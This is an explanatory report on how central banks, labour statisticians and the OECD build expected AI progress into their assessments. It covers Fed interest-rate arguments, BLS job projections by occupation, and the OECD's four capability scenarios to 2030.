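A central bank sets a short-term interest rate to keep inflation low, at about 2 percent a year in most rich countries. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) makes this decision eight times a year, but it still has reason to consider what AI will be able to do in 2035. Companies and households already spend money based on what they expect AI to do later, and that spending affects current prices.

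### From expected progress to interest rates

Inflation tends to rise when people want to buy more than the economy can produce, and to fall when they want to buy less. AI changes both demand and productive capacity, but at different times. A company that expects better models orders chips and data centres this year, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. Productive capacity grows only once AI makes work more efficient, which may take years. The table uses invented figures, where 100 is the level without AI.

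| Case | Demand now | Capacity now | Demand in five years | Capacity in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People expect gains, and the gains arrive | 102 | 100 | 104 | 104 |
| Gains arrive as a surprise | 100 | 100 | 102 | 104 |
| People expect gains, but none arrive | 102 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

When people expect productivity gains from AI, demand initially exceeds capacity, and the central bank has reason to raise its interest rate. If the gains are unexpected, spending lags behind capacity and the bank can cut the rate. A boom looks the same in its first year whether or not the expected gains later arrive, and it calls for the same rate that year. The rate today therefore depends on what investors believe about future AI, even if they turn out to be wrong.

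Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks, examined AI's effect on inflation in more detail. In *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) explain that AI lowers inflation if demand lags behind supply and raises it if demand runs ahead. *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, also by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, models an economy with many industries. In that model, AI lowers inflation at first if nobody anticipates the gains, but raises it immediately if everyone does.

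Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, quotes the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, as saying that the AI buildout is now "exerting upward pressure on demand and inflation". Jefferson gave no date for the productivity gains that could lower inflation. The buildout has sharply increased demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record.

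The BIS model treats AI as one permanent rise in productivity, larger in some industries than in others. If AI keeps improving faster than people expect, each new AI model gives investors another reason to spend before the gains from the last one have arrived. Demand could then stay ahead of capacity for years, even as productivity rises.

Expected progress also affects the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down an economy whose inflation is on target. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and firms that expect high returns want to borrow more. Both raise the price of borrowing. A textbook formula puts the neutral rate, before adding inflation, at

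neutral rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × growth of consumption per person).

If impatience is 0.5 percent, growth is 1.5 percent and the weight on growth is 1, the neutral rate is 2 percent, or 4 percent with 2 percent inflation. If AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth, as the Congressional Budget Office expects, the rate including inflation rises to 4.1 percent. It rises to 5 percent if AI adds 1 point and 7 percent if AI adds 3. Some economists use a weight of 2, which doubles each increase. An assumption about AI's capabilities can therefore change where interest rates eventually settle by several points, and affect the cost of a 30-year mortgage or government bond today, even if it hardly matters for the Fed's next meeting.

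### The argument for lower rates

Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chairman in May 2026, based his case for cutting interest rates largely on AI. He argued that AI lets firms produce more per hour, so they can pay higher wages without raising prices. On this view, the economy can grow quickly without adding to inflation, and a central bank that treats fast growth as a warning sign would hold growth back for no reason. According to GlobeSt (2026), Warsh called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes, past, present, and future" in December 2025.

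Warsh's supporters cite the 1990s. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, resisted calls for higher rates in 1996 because he thought computers were raising productivity by more than the official figures showed. Inflation stayed low. Fortune (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the country could have another such boom if the Fed did not throw "the brakes on". President Trump, who had repeatedly demanded lower rates, chose Warsh as Fed chairman in January.

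Critics question the size of the effect. Lawder and Cowan (2026) observe that the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of 0.1 point a year weakens the case for lower rates. GlobeSt describes a survey of 45 academic economists by the Financial Times and the University of Chicago, in which 58 percent thought AI would change inflation by 0.2 percent or less. The strength of this objection depends on what it assumes about AI. The budget office's figure describes wider use of generative AI, with no stated improvement in the technology, so anyone who expects much better models can reasonably set it aside.

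However, better models do not solve Warsh's timing problem. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls his optimism a long-run bet made while AI is adding to inflation. Kedia (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*, warns that treating lower inflation from AI as guaranteed could lead the Fed to cut rates too early. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, accepts that a productivity boom can justify lower rates, but only if it comes as a surprise. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) reports his comparison of 1995, when a boom had begun but few people had recognised it, with 1999, when everyone was celebrating it and share prices reflected it. The Fed began raising rates in mid-1999.

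The present looks much more like 1999. In his speech *In Our Time*, given in August at the Fed's annual Jackson Hole conference, Warsh (2026) reported that business investment in equipment and intangible assets such as software had grown by about 9 percent in a year, and that AI probably accounted for more than half of this year's growth in capital spending. Companies would not invest this much in AI if they had not yet noticed its benefits.

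Other critics argue that even a real and lasting boom would call for higher rates, because it would raise the neutral rate. Jefferson said in November that permanently faster productivity growth may raise interest rates by making firms want to invest more (reported by Rugaber). Roubini (2026) adds that the net effect on nominal rates is uncertain, because lower inflation could reduce them even if real rates rise. But a central bank with a firm 2 percent target would not let inflation stay below it, so any such reduction should be temporary. Fed governor Michael Barr said in February that the AI boom is "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates" (quoted in Charles Schwab's *Fed Watch*).

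Warsh's description of AI supports these critics. In November he said AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. A one-time gain in efficiency raises the neutral rate only while the economy is catching up to its new level, but faster research would raise it for as long as growth stays high. Warsh's case for permanently low rates is therefore weaker the more capable he expects AI to be.

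The strongest part of his argument is about what the Fed can measure. He pointed out at Jackson Hole that central bankers cannot observe the economy's capacity directly and have to infer it from activity. If AI were already raising capacity by more than the statistics show, raising rates would put people out of work needlessly. That is possible, and Greenspan was right about something similar. But inflation is well above target, which suggests that demand is already too high, so the Fed would need stronger evidence than Greenspan had.

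AI could also lead to lower interest rates if it replaced many workers who could not find other jobs. Those workers would spend less, which would give the Fed reason to cut rates. But the Fed would still have to work out whether higher unemployment meant that the economy had spare capacity, the problem that participants in the IMF's workshop raised.

As chairman, Warsh has not acted on his earlier argument. He said in August that inflation of 3.7 percent should be the Fed's main concern. Schneider reports that a quarter-point rise is expected in December, from a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. That would raise the midpoint of the range to about 4.1 percent, above the median Fed policymaker's June projection of 3.8 percent for the end of the year (Warsh 2026, *Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*).

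### What the scenarios assume about AI

In November, Warsh described three scenarios that Fed staff had produced with simplified economic models. Stan (2026), in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*, summarises them:

- AI raises productivity, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and the economy stays close to full employment.
- Growth is also above average, but AI replaces workers and unemployment rises.
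- AI disappoints after heavy investment, share prices fall, and unemployment rises. The economy recovers, but without the productivity gains.

These scenarios do not state what AI capabilities they assume, and they have no dates. The first two could involve the same AI, with firms redesigning jobs in one and cutting them in the other. Warsh called the scenarios illustrative. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that many other outcomes are possible, "probably including one that will prove most accurate".

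Barr's earlier speeches contrasted incremental progress with a transformation of the economy. His February speech, *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* (2026), described three possible futures, including what Gioino (2026) reports as a "jobless boom". Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) describes a range from widespread adoption that wrecks the job market to uptake that stalls completely. Uptake could stall because models had stopped improving, or because customers did not want to use good ones. The reason would make a large difference to interest rates, because investors who still expected better models would probably keep building data centres through a temporary slowdown in adoption.

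The Dallas Fed, one of the system's 12 regional banks, went much further in a June 2025 article by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr, which extends a chart of American output per person to 2050. The Dallas Fed puts average growth since 1870 at about 1.9 percent a year, through two world wars and the arrival of electricity and computers. According to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, one of the new paths rises almost vertically and another falls to zero because humanity goes extinct. A more realistic path adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

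The vertical path represents a technological singularity, usually understood as the point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that humans can no longer control progress. Extinction also implies extremely capable AI, so both paths rest on a rough assumption about capability. The 0.3-point path treats AI as another technology like electricity. If the gain lasted from 2024 to 2050, output per person would end up about 8 percent above trend. The chart shows no path between that and the vertical line, although AI that did half of all office work by 2040 would fall between them. These intermediate outcomes matter most to a central bank, because interest rate policy would be of little or no use in a singularity or after extinction.

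Even so, beliefs about the extremes could affect rates beforehand. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be either enormously rich or dead in 2045. Either belief, if common, would push interest rates up.

The BIS connects paths for AI to interest rates more directly. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* includes a simulation in which output comes from many separate tasks and firms can invest in automating them one after another. The scenarios range from business as usual, through a limited boost to productivity, to transformative AI. For each, the BIS calculates growth, labour's share of income and the neutral interest rate in 2040. Of these analyses, this one comes closest to an explicit trajectory for AI, because the range of work that machines do can grow over time. But that range is a quantity in a model, so a reader could not check it against a new AI system's test results.

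In one scenario, the "demand bottleneck", capable AI does not bring fast growth or the higher interest rates that textbook theory links to faster technological progress. The model has two kinds of household, one of which spends a larger part of any extra income. If automation moves income towards the households that save more, spending grows too slowly to buy everything that AI could produce. Firms expect this and stop automating, so productivity stalls even though the technology could do more. The result depends on the savers continuing to put money aside despite having few profitable uses for it. A government could ease the bottleneck by taxing some of that money and giving it to workers.

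The earlier BIS model, in Aldasoro and colleagues' *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, is closer to a fixed-capability assessment. It builds on studies that measured how much the AI available at the time increased workers' output. The model covers the short and the long run, but all of the change over time comes from the economy adjusting to a given productivity gain.

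None of this work is a central bank forecast. The BIS does not set any country's interest rate, and the Dallas Fed's article was research. The Fed's published projections are medians of its policymakers' individual forecasts of growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates, so a staff scenario can affect them only by changing those forecasts. In June the median inflation projection was 3.6 percent for 2026 and 2.3 percent for 2027. Policymakers do not publish the assumptions behind their individual forecasts, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of the expected fall comes from AI.

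Warsh has set up a task force on productivity and jobs that could change this. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) names its leaders as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Stanford economist Charles Jones, on leave at Anthropic, and the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma. They should know more than most central bankers about how fast AI is improving, but all three work for organisations that benefit when others expect a lot from it. Warsh asked at Jackson Hole whether the next generation of models will need even more capital or will help to design cheaper ways of building AI. An answer would be useful because heavy borrowing for data centres pushes rates up, and cheaper AI would relieve that pressure. He also said that AI had progressed faster than even its enthusiasts predicted, but said in the same speech that the task forces' advice would have no bearing on current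 decisions.

### Falling share prices and cyberattacks

The Fed staff's scenario of disappointment is mainly about financial stability. In August, according to Warsh, companies could borrow at rates only slightly above the government's, and banks' lending standards were fairly easy. Lenders who charge little for risk have little to cover losses if data centres earn less than their owners promised. If the Fed raises rates to contain inflation, the buildout becomes more expensive to finance, which might set off the fall in share prices. If the fall came while inflation was still near 4 percent, the Fed would be slower to cut rates than in an ordinary slump.

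The scenario assumes that investors lose money because AI fails to raise productivity. They could also lose money because good AI becomes cheap, as in the IMF's investment bust. Warsh raised that possibility at Jackson Hole when he asked whether older models will end up selling for little more than they cost to run. If cheap AI caused the losses, the neutral rate could stay high after the crash.

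Warsh also warned in November that AI "empowers all, including bad actors", and said the Fed was thinking especially about weaknesses in critical infrastructure. None of the three staff scenarios, as he described them, includes a cyberattack. Yet this is the risk for which a central bank least needs a forecast because, as the IMF's Georgieva stressed, AI can already find and exploit software flaws. Attackers also adopt AI faster than the firms they attack, because a criminal group can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a bank has to test each software fix before applying it to the systems that hold customers' accounts.

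The Fed's useful powers against such an attack are its supervision of banks and its control of the payment systems it runs, not interest rates. It can use these powers now to require faster repairs and working backups. An assessment based on today's AI is enough to justify those requirements, but it would be a poor guide to how strong the defences must be in five years, since the attackers' models will have improved by then too.

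## Official projections of jobs by occupation

Students choosing a degree and colleges deciding which courses to run often want to know how many jobs an occupation will offer in ten years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes an estimate every year for about 800 occupations, and state agencies build on it. Oregon, for example, uses the bureau's research on AI in its own projections to 2034 (Cunningham, 2026, *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*), so the bureau's assumptions about AI can affect career advice in the state.

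### How the bureau projects an occupation

The bureau first projects the labour force and the whole economy, then employment in each of about 300 industries. Finally, it divides each industry's jobs among occupations according to the industry's mix of staff. Suppose insurers have a million employees, 5 percent of them claims adjusters. If the industry grows to 1.1 million employees and analysts expect software to reduce the adjusters' share to 4 percent, the number of adjusters falls from 50,000 to 44,000.

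AI mainly affects that last step, where it can lower an occupation's share by making workers more productive or raise it by creating demand for their skills. It affects total employment much less. In its overview of the 2024–34 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes full employment in the final year so that recessions don't distort the long-run projections. The projections can therefore show AI moving jobs between occupations but not causing mass unemployment, whatever AI can do by then.

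The Bureau of Labor Statistics also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. Its factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, updated in August 2026, notes that AI might progress faster than technology has in the past, but the bureau publishes no alternative projection for that case. In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) explain why they expect gradual effects. Technology has displaced workers before, they write, but displacement "tends to take longer than technologists typically expect".

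That is a reason to expect slow adoption, but it leaves open how much AI will improve in the meantime. The three bureau economists used information available in June 2024 and expected AI to affect mainly occupations whose core tasks it could replicate "in its current form". The occupational adjustments therefore combine an assessment that holds AI's capabilities fixed, which the bureau updates each year, with a general allowance for technology advancing at its usual speed.

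The 2026 research covered newer systems, including AI agents. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics also uses exposure scores to choose which occupations to study, and it has relied on scores from 2021, later updated with those of Eloundou and colleagues. The bureau could therefore overlook an occupation that only recent models can affect. Its new *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, a guide for career planning, combines three theoretical measures of exposure with records of how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The bureau warns that the theoretical measures reflect AI capabilities as of mid-2023 at the latest.

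### The case studies

Machovec and colleagues explain how AI entered the projections for 2023–33. The table adds figures from the following year's round.

| Occupation | Change, 2023–33 | Change, 2024–34 | What the bureau expects from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9 percent | +15.8 percent | Faster coding, but more software to build |
| Personal financial advisers | +17.1 percent | +9.6 percent | Competition from apps, though older clients prefer a person |
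| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2 percent | +0.2 percent | Faster research and document review |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −4.4 percent | −5.1 percent | Damage estimates generated from photographs |
| All occupations | +4.0 percent | +3.1 percent | |

Even the projected declines are small. In its list of factors behind the 2024–34 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects software and AI to "automate much of this work" for claims adjusters, yet it projects that their employment will fall by only about 5% over the decade. Both can be true only if insurers adopt the software very slowly or find a great deal of other work for their adjusters.

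Some reasons to expect continued demand would still hold if AI became much better. Regulations require civil engineers to review and approve designs, and older savers may want a human adviser however good the software becomes. Other reasons depend on the weaknesses of 2024 models. Machovec and colleagues expect lawyers to keep reviewing AI's work partly because it makes errors and "existing AI tools cannot provide the legal context a human can". That was a fair description of the tools in 2024, but it helps support a projection that employment of lawyers will grow by 5.2 percent by 2033.

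### The 2026 projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, estimates that total employment will grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. This 3.5 percent gain would be about a third of the previous decade's. Health care and social assistance would account for well over a third of the new jobs, mostly because the population is ageing.

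| Occupational group | Change, 2024–34 | Change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | +12.4 percent | +13.3 percent |
| Computer and mathematical | +10.1 percent | +7.3 percent |
| Production | −1.1 percent | −0.4 percent |
| Sales | −2.0 percent | −1.4 percent |
| Office and administrative support | −3.9 percent | −4.0 percent |

Office work is projected to lose the most jobs, 752,100, and the bureau cites AI as one cause. Its previous projection was a loss of 761,900, so another year of progress in AI barely changed the projection for the jobs that office software affects most directly. The bureau also expects AI to create work. It projects 120,400 more jobs at companies that run data centres and similar services, and higher employment in power generation because of demand for electricity.

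The bureau advises readers to focus on the direction and relative size of the changes more than the exact numbers. It adjusts for new technology "conservatively", when it finds convincing evidence of a lasting structural change. This rule keeps hype out of the projections, but when AI's effect on an occupation is uncertain, the bureau in effect assumes that the occupation's historical trend will continue.

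### A global snapshot and a British assessment

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, doesn't attach a date to its estimates of AI's effects. With a Polish research institute, it built an exposure index from nearly 30,000 job descriptions, using worker surveys, expert reviews and AI models. *AI threatens one in four jobs* (UN News, 2025) reports that a quarter of jobs worldwide are potentially exposed to generative AI. The share is 34 percent in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income ones. In high-income countries, 9.6 percent of women's jobs are in the category most at risk of automation, nearly three times the share for men, largely because more women do clerical work.

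The ILO study concludes that AI is more likely to transform jobs than to eliminate them, because few jobs consist entirely of tasks that "current AI technology" can automate. This conclusion will hold in later years only if AI remains unable to automate the other tasks. The ILO developed the index in 2023 and had revised it by 2025, so governments that use it to plan training can compare the first results with at least one later set.

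The UK technology department's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published in January, starts from the trend in capabilities. It cites the same seven-month doubling time as the US Council of Economic Advisers for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete in coding, cybersecurity and research. It also cites a test on more than 1,300 professional tasks, which took experts seven hours on average. The best model's work matched or beat an expert's on nearly half of them, although the tasks were more precisely specified than most real work.

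However, the UK government makes no projection from this trend. Its figure of about 70 percent of workers in exposed occupations comes from an IMF index that uses the 2021 scores, and its estimate of productivity gains comes from the OECD. It notes that the experiments it cites on individual occupations were done before more advanced reasoning models and agents appeared. It uses the trend only to support its judgement that large effects have become more plausible, and it lists progress in AI capability first among the indicators to monitor. The government's separate *AI Scenarios 2030* does set out three paths for capability, with labour displacement as one of the uncertainties.

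Projecting job numbers from this trend would be hard. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a system limited to one-hour tasks in 2026 would be succeeded by one that can complete tasks of more than 100,000 hours by 2036, which is longer than a typical career. An agency would have to decide when the trend will slow and how firms would use an agent that can work alone for a month. The assessment leaves both questions open, which is reasonable in a first review of the evidence, but ministers still have no estimate of how continued progress would affect employment.

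### Software developers

Software development is a good test of these methods because AI has improved especially fast at coding. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, part of its careers handbook, projects that the number of developers will grow 10 percent, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035. Two rounds earlier, the bureau projected growth of 17.9 percent. For the round in between, *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* gives 15.8 percent. The bureau now expects about 100,000 fewer developers in 2035 than it had earlier projected for 2033. It doesn't say how much of the change is due to AI.

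Employment in an occupation grows if demand for its output rises faster than output per worker. If each developer produced twice as much by 2035, 10 percent more developers would produce 2.2 times as much software, and demand would have to rise to match. According to the handbook, demand should be strong because AI products, robotics, connected devices and computer security all need software. The handbook does not give the productivity gain that demand must exceed. The 2024–34 list of factors likewise includes only reasons for growth in developer jobs, but it attributes projected job losses among computer programmers, whom the bureau counts separately, to AI and other tools that automate coding.

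That distinction made more sense in June 2024. Machovec and colleagues described AI as a tool that developers could use to write, test and document code and to draft descriptions of what users want. A person still had to assemble the pieces. At the rate the UK government cites, the length of task an agent can do alone would have grown about twentyfold between then and December 2026. The strongest agents can now often complete work that would take an experienced developer a day or longer. That work includes much of the testing, maintenance and documentation that the handbook lists among developers' duties, as well as coding, which the handbook says is not their "primary responsibility".

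Working out what a customer needs and deciding what is worth building are harder to hand over to AI. In Epoch AI's November trial on its own work, even the best models fell short of what the group expects from an employee. The bureau may therefore be right that the occupation will last, but people in it would work quite differently than they did in 2024, and a company might need fewer of them for each product.

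Employment data do not yet show a collapse in developer jobs. The bureau counted 1.5 percent more developers in 2025 than in 2023, but steady growth towards its projected 17.9 percent increase would have added more than twice as many. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) finds that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to $148,000.

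Young developers are doing much worse. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that their employment has fallen by 20 percent while software job listings have risen by 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related roles. Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) describes a difficult market for new graduates. In Britain, the number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming fell by 44 percent in 2024, according to the UK government's assessment.

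AI is a plausible cause, since it does the kind of well-defined work that firms used to give beginners. But interest rates began rising in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and technology firms are especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Firms cutting costs also often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young workers first. The growth in senior listings makes a general slump a less convincing explanation for 2026 than it was for 2023.

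The bureau's headline figure could obscure this shift for years. The figure is 106,100 projected openings a year for developers and software testers together, but growth accounts for only about 18,500 of them. The rest come from people who retire or change occupation. If firms use AI instead of replacing those people, the openings disappear without any dismissals.

### Has technology usually changed jobs slowly?

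Machovec and colleagues support their case for gradual change with the example of truck drivers. In the 2010s, many people expected self-driving vehicles to replace them, but the bureau left its projections unadjusted because it expected regulation and public safety concerns to slow adoption. The number of heavy-truck drivers then rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

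Their other example supports the bureau less well than they suggest. Digital cameras were about to replace film in the early 2000s, and the bureau projected that employment of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014. Employment fell by 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. The bureau was right about the direction, even without historical data showing a decline, but the loss was nearly three times as large as it had projected.

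Few of the obstacles that slowed self-driving trucks apply to software developers, who are more like the photographic workers in that respect. A firm can try a coding agent without buying vehicles or, in most cases, getting a regulator's approval, and its developers already work on computers. The important difference is demand, since digital cameras removed the need to develop film, whereas cheaper coding may lead companies to order far more software.

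Broader studies have mostly supported the bureau so far. The UK government cites an analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale, which found that the mix of US occupations was not changing faster than in earlier technological transitions. It also cites Danish research that found no measurable effect of AI adoption on workers' earnings or hours, even among intensive daily users. Both studies date from 2025, so they provide little evidence about the agents that arrived later.

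Customer service is the clearest sign that change may not stay gradual. In its 2024–34 projections, the bureau expected the number of representatives to fall by 153,700 over ten years. According to the Daily Herald, it fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025 alone. One year of survey data can mislead, and moving call centres abroad can also reduce the number. Still, the projection issued in 2026 starts after that fall and, as TechInformed reports, spreads a further loss of 141,800 jobs over the next ten years.

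The bureau's main safeguard is publishing new projections every year, and its reductions for software developers suggest that it responds to evidence. Annual updates mainly help people who can change their plans every year. But a student who began a four-year computing degree in autumn 2024, when the bureau projected 17.9 percent growth in software developer jobs, saw that figure fall by more than two-fifths before the third year began.

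## The OECD's four paths for AI progress to 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that the OECD published in February 2026, describes four paths that AI capabilities could take by the middle of 2030. This makes it an explicit-trajectory assessment, whereas the official assessments so far project an economy, a budget or a workforce and treat AI as one influence among many.

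The OECD reviewed the research and interviewed nine specialists in computer science, robotics and AI safety. It then built the scenarios with methods from strategic foresight, such as listing what drives AI progress and asking how each driver might change. It also extended past trends in test results to make the scenarios more concrete, and an OECD expert group reviewed the drafts. The evidence on AI capabilities runs to October 2025. The OECD did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

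### Nine abilities on a five-point scale

The scenarios use the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with nine human abilities. Each scale runs from level 1, which covers problems that computers solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages, to level 5, at which AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped build the scales. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that good tests exist for language and vision but not for social interaction or creativity, which have to be assessed by expert judgement.

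| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if progress slows | 2030 if progress continues | 2030 if progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
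| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means checking one's own reasoning. At level 2 an AI system can adjust its approach when it is unsure, and at level 3 it can also evaluate what it knows and use unfamiliar information.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* explains that the lower levels describe steps AI has already taken and the upper levels those still ahead, so no ability scored above 3. A score of 3 therefore does not mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability. The scores also combine different systems. Creativity scored 3 because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, while language models were typically at level 2.

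The ratings date from November 2024, before most reasoning models and the agents of 2025. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026, too late for Hobbs and colleagues, so they used the old scores as their starting point for 2025. Some of the improvement they project to 2030 may therefore have happened before they started writing.

### The scenarios

- **Progress stalls.** AI in 2030 closely resembles the best AI of 2025. It handles short, clearly defined tasks, but people have to give it detailed instructions and check the results. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which stopped rising around 1960.
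- **Progress slows.** AI is a useful assistant that can reason like a researcher in mathematics and science and do computer work that takes a person hours or days. People still define the tasks and review important decisions. Antibiotic discovery slowed in a similar way after the 1960s.
- **Progress continues.** AI completes many month-long professional projects if they are entirely digital, with people giving only general directions. The parallel is Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years.
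- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work and can revise its own long-term goals as circumstances change. Robots still mostly lag behind people. The parallel is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell at an increasing rate.

Each scenario has two variants. In "digital-only AI", for example, AI has most of the abilities of "progress continues", but robots are no better than in 2024. This variant would affect accountants far more than builders, so the choice of variant could matter as much to an employment forecast as the choice between neighbouring scenarios. The two variants of "progress accelerates" are artificial general intelligence, which reaches level 5 on every scale, and superintelligence, which exceeds human level on all seven non-physical abilities.

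### Four curves from one trend

An annex turns the scenarios into numbers by using time horizons at 50 percent success. In software engineering, the longest horizon was 137 minutes, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5, and it had been doubling about every seven months. (The annex also gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, apparently a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.) The scenarios differ in what happens to the doubling time:

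- If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stays there.
- If progress slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last, so the doublings take 7 months, then 9.1, then 11.8.
- If progress continues, every doubling takes seven months.
- If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, so the doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7.

For the accelerating curve, the time needed for *n* doublings is

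7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

This never exceeds 70 months, however large *n* becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite task length in less than six years. Hobbs and colleagues avoid that result by stopping all the curves at a task length of one month, because they think longer horizons are not very informative about capability.

| Type of task | 2025 | Doubling time | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
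|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | over a month |
| Hard mathematics problems | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 3 hours | 17 days | over a month | over a month |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours | over a month | over a month |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | over a month |
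| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | over a month |
| Driving without human intervention | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

The days in these projections are 24 hours long. The annex counts a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, but a person doing the task would work perhaps eight hours a day. "2 days" of software engineering therefore means about six working days, and "24 days" means 576 hours, or more than 14 weeks of full-time work. In the description of "progress continues", AI does projects that take a person roughly a month. If that means an ordinary working month, the tasks on the curve are more than three times as long as those in the description.

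A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for most employers. Horizons at 80 percent success would be five to ten times shorter, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

Small changes in the doubling time have large effects where the trend is fast. For computer use, the horizon in 2030 is three hours if progress slows and at least 240 times longer if it continues. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 percent speed-up "relatively arbitrary" and show the effect of changing it. The accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 with a 30 percent speed-up and in 2034 with a 3 percent speed-up. Even with no speed-up it would arrive by 2037, though electricity shortages could slow progress after 2030.

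### The lower scenarios in December 2026

The annex's rules can be applied to dates before 2030. The table starts each curve at GPT-5's release in August 2025.

| Software horizon at 50 percent success | December 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Progress slows | 9 hours | 18 hours |
| Progress continues | 11 hours | 37 hours |
| Progress accelerates | 13 hours | 66 hours |

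The strongest agents now often complete day-long software tasks, which is well above the plateau in "progress stalls". AI in that scenario can also do only some university-level mathematics, whereas AI has now solved famous problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. The scenario has failed as Hobbs and colleagues dated it, with a plateau soon after 2025.

The other three curves are only four hours apart in December 2026, too close to tell apart using day-long software tasks. Other evidence counts against an early slowdown. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen faster since GPT-5 than before, and AI can already do the researcher-level mathematics that the "progress slows" path describes for 2030.

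That scenario still looks reasonable in other respects. Its AI needs people to define tasks, supply context and review important decisions, which fits Hong's finding that no model met her employer's standard for an employee. Progress could also slow. Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau, but that plateau would be well above the capabilities in "progress stalls". A ministry that wants a cautious scenario should now start from AI's capabilities in December 2026.

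### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios". They think AI in 2030 could plausibly be about as capable as in 2025 or broadly surpass people. They list reasons for and against each path. Larger training runs might stop producing better models, for example, but past rates of invention make at least some improvement likely. AI might speed up its own development, but in one trial experienced developers worked about 20 percent more slowly with AI tools.

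They argue that nobody has a sound basis for assigning probabilities to the scenarios. The interviewees had little confidence in their own predictions and disagreed widely. Some thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even in several decades. An average of nine such predictions would look far more precise than it was. Scenarios also have a different purpose from forecasts. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* describes them as a way to find a "resilient course of action" under a range of future conditions.

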